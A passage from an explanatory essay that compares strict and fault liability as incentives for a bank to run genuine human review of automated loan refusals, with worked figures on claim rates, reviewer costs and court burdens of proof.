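Under strict liability, the bank saves only on the 1,000 refusals it prevents. Under fault liability, it also stops paying for the other 750, because it is no longer careless. If courts never accept nominal review as genuine (*q* is zero), fault liability gives the bank a financial reason to hire once about 26% of the people affected would claim, compared with 45% under strict liability. If courts accept it half the time, the figure for fault liability rises to 51%. Strict liability gives the bank the stronger incentive once *q* exceeds about 43%.

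Both incentives fail if hardly anyone claims. At the 5% appeal rate that Cigna's staff expected, the bank would save €50,000 under strict liability and at most €87,500 under a fault rule, far less than the reviewers cost. Most refused applicants don't know that anything went wrong, and few would sue over €1,000 if they did. Collective actions such as the one against Workday can increase the number of claims, because one claimant with a lawyer can bring in thousands of people who would not have sued alone.

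Another limitation of strict liability is that it does not ensure that a human considers each case. The bank could keep its single reviewer and buy a better model that makes four wrong recommendations a day instead of ten. If he still caught 30% of them, he would miss about 700 a year, slightly fewer than ten reviewers would miss with the old model. The bank's compensation bill would fall just as much, but nobody would be reading the files. Fewer applicants would be wrongly refused, but the electrician would still have nobody who could explain her refusal.

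A fault rule rewards the bank for carrying out the review, provided that courts can tell whether it did. They are more likely to be able to tell if the bank has to prove that its review was real, as the Amsterdam court required of Uber, because the bank has the logs and test results while the electrician has only the letter.
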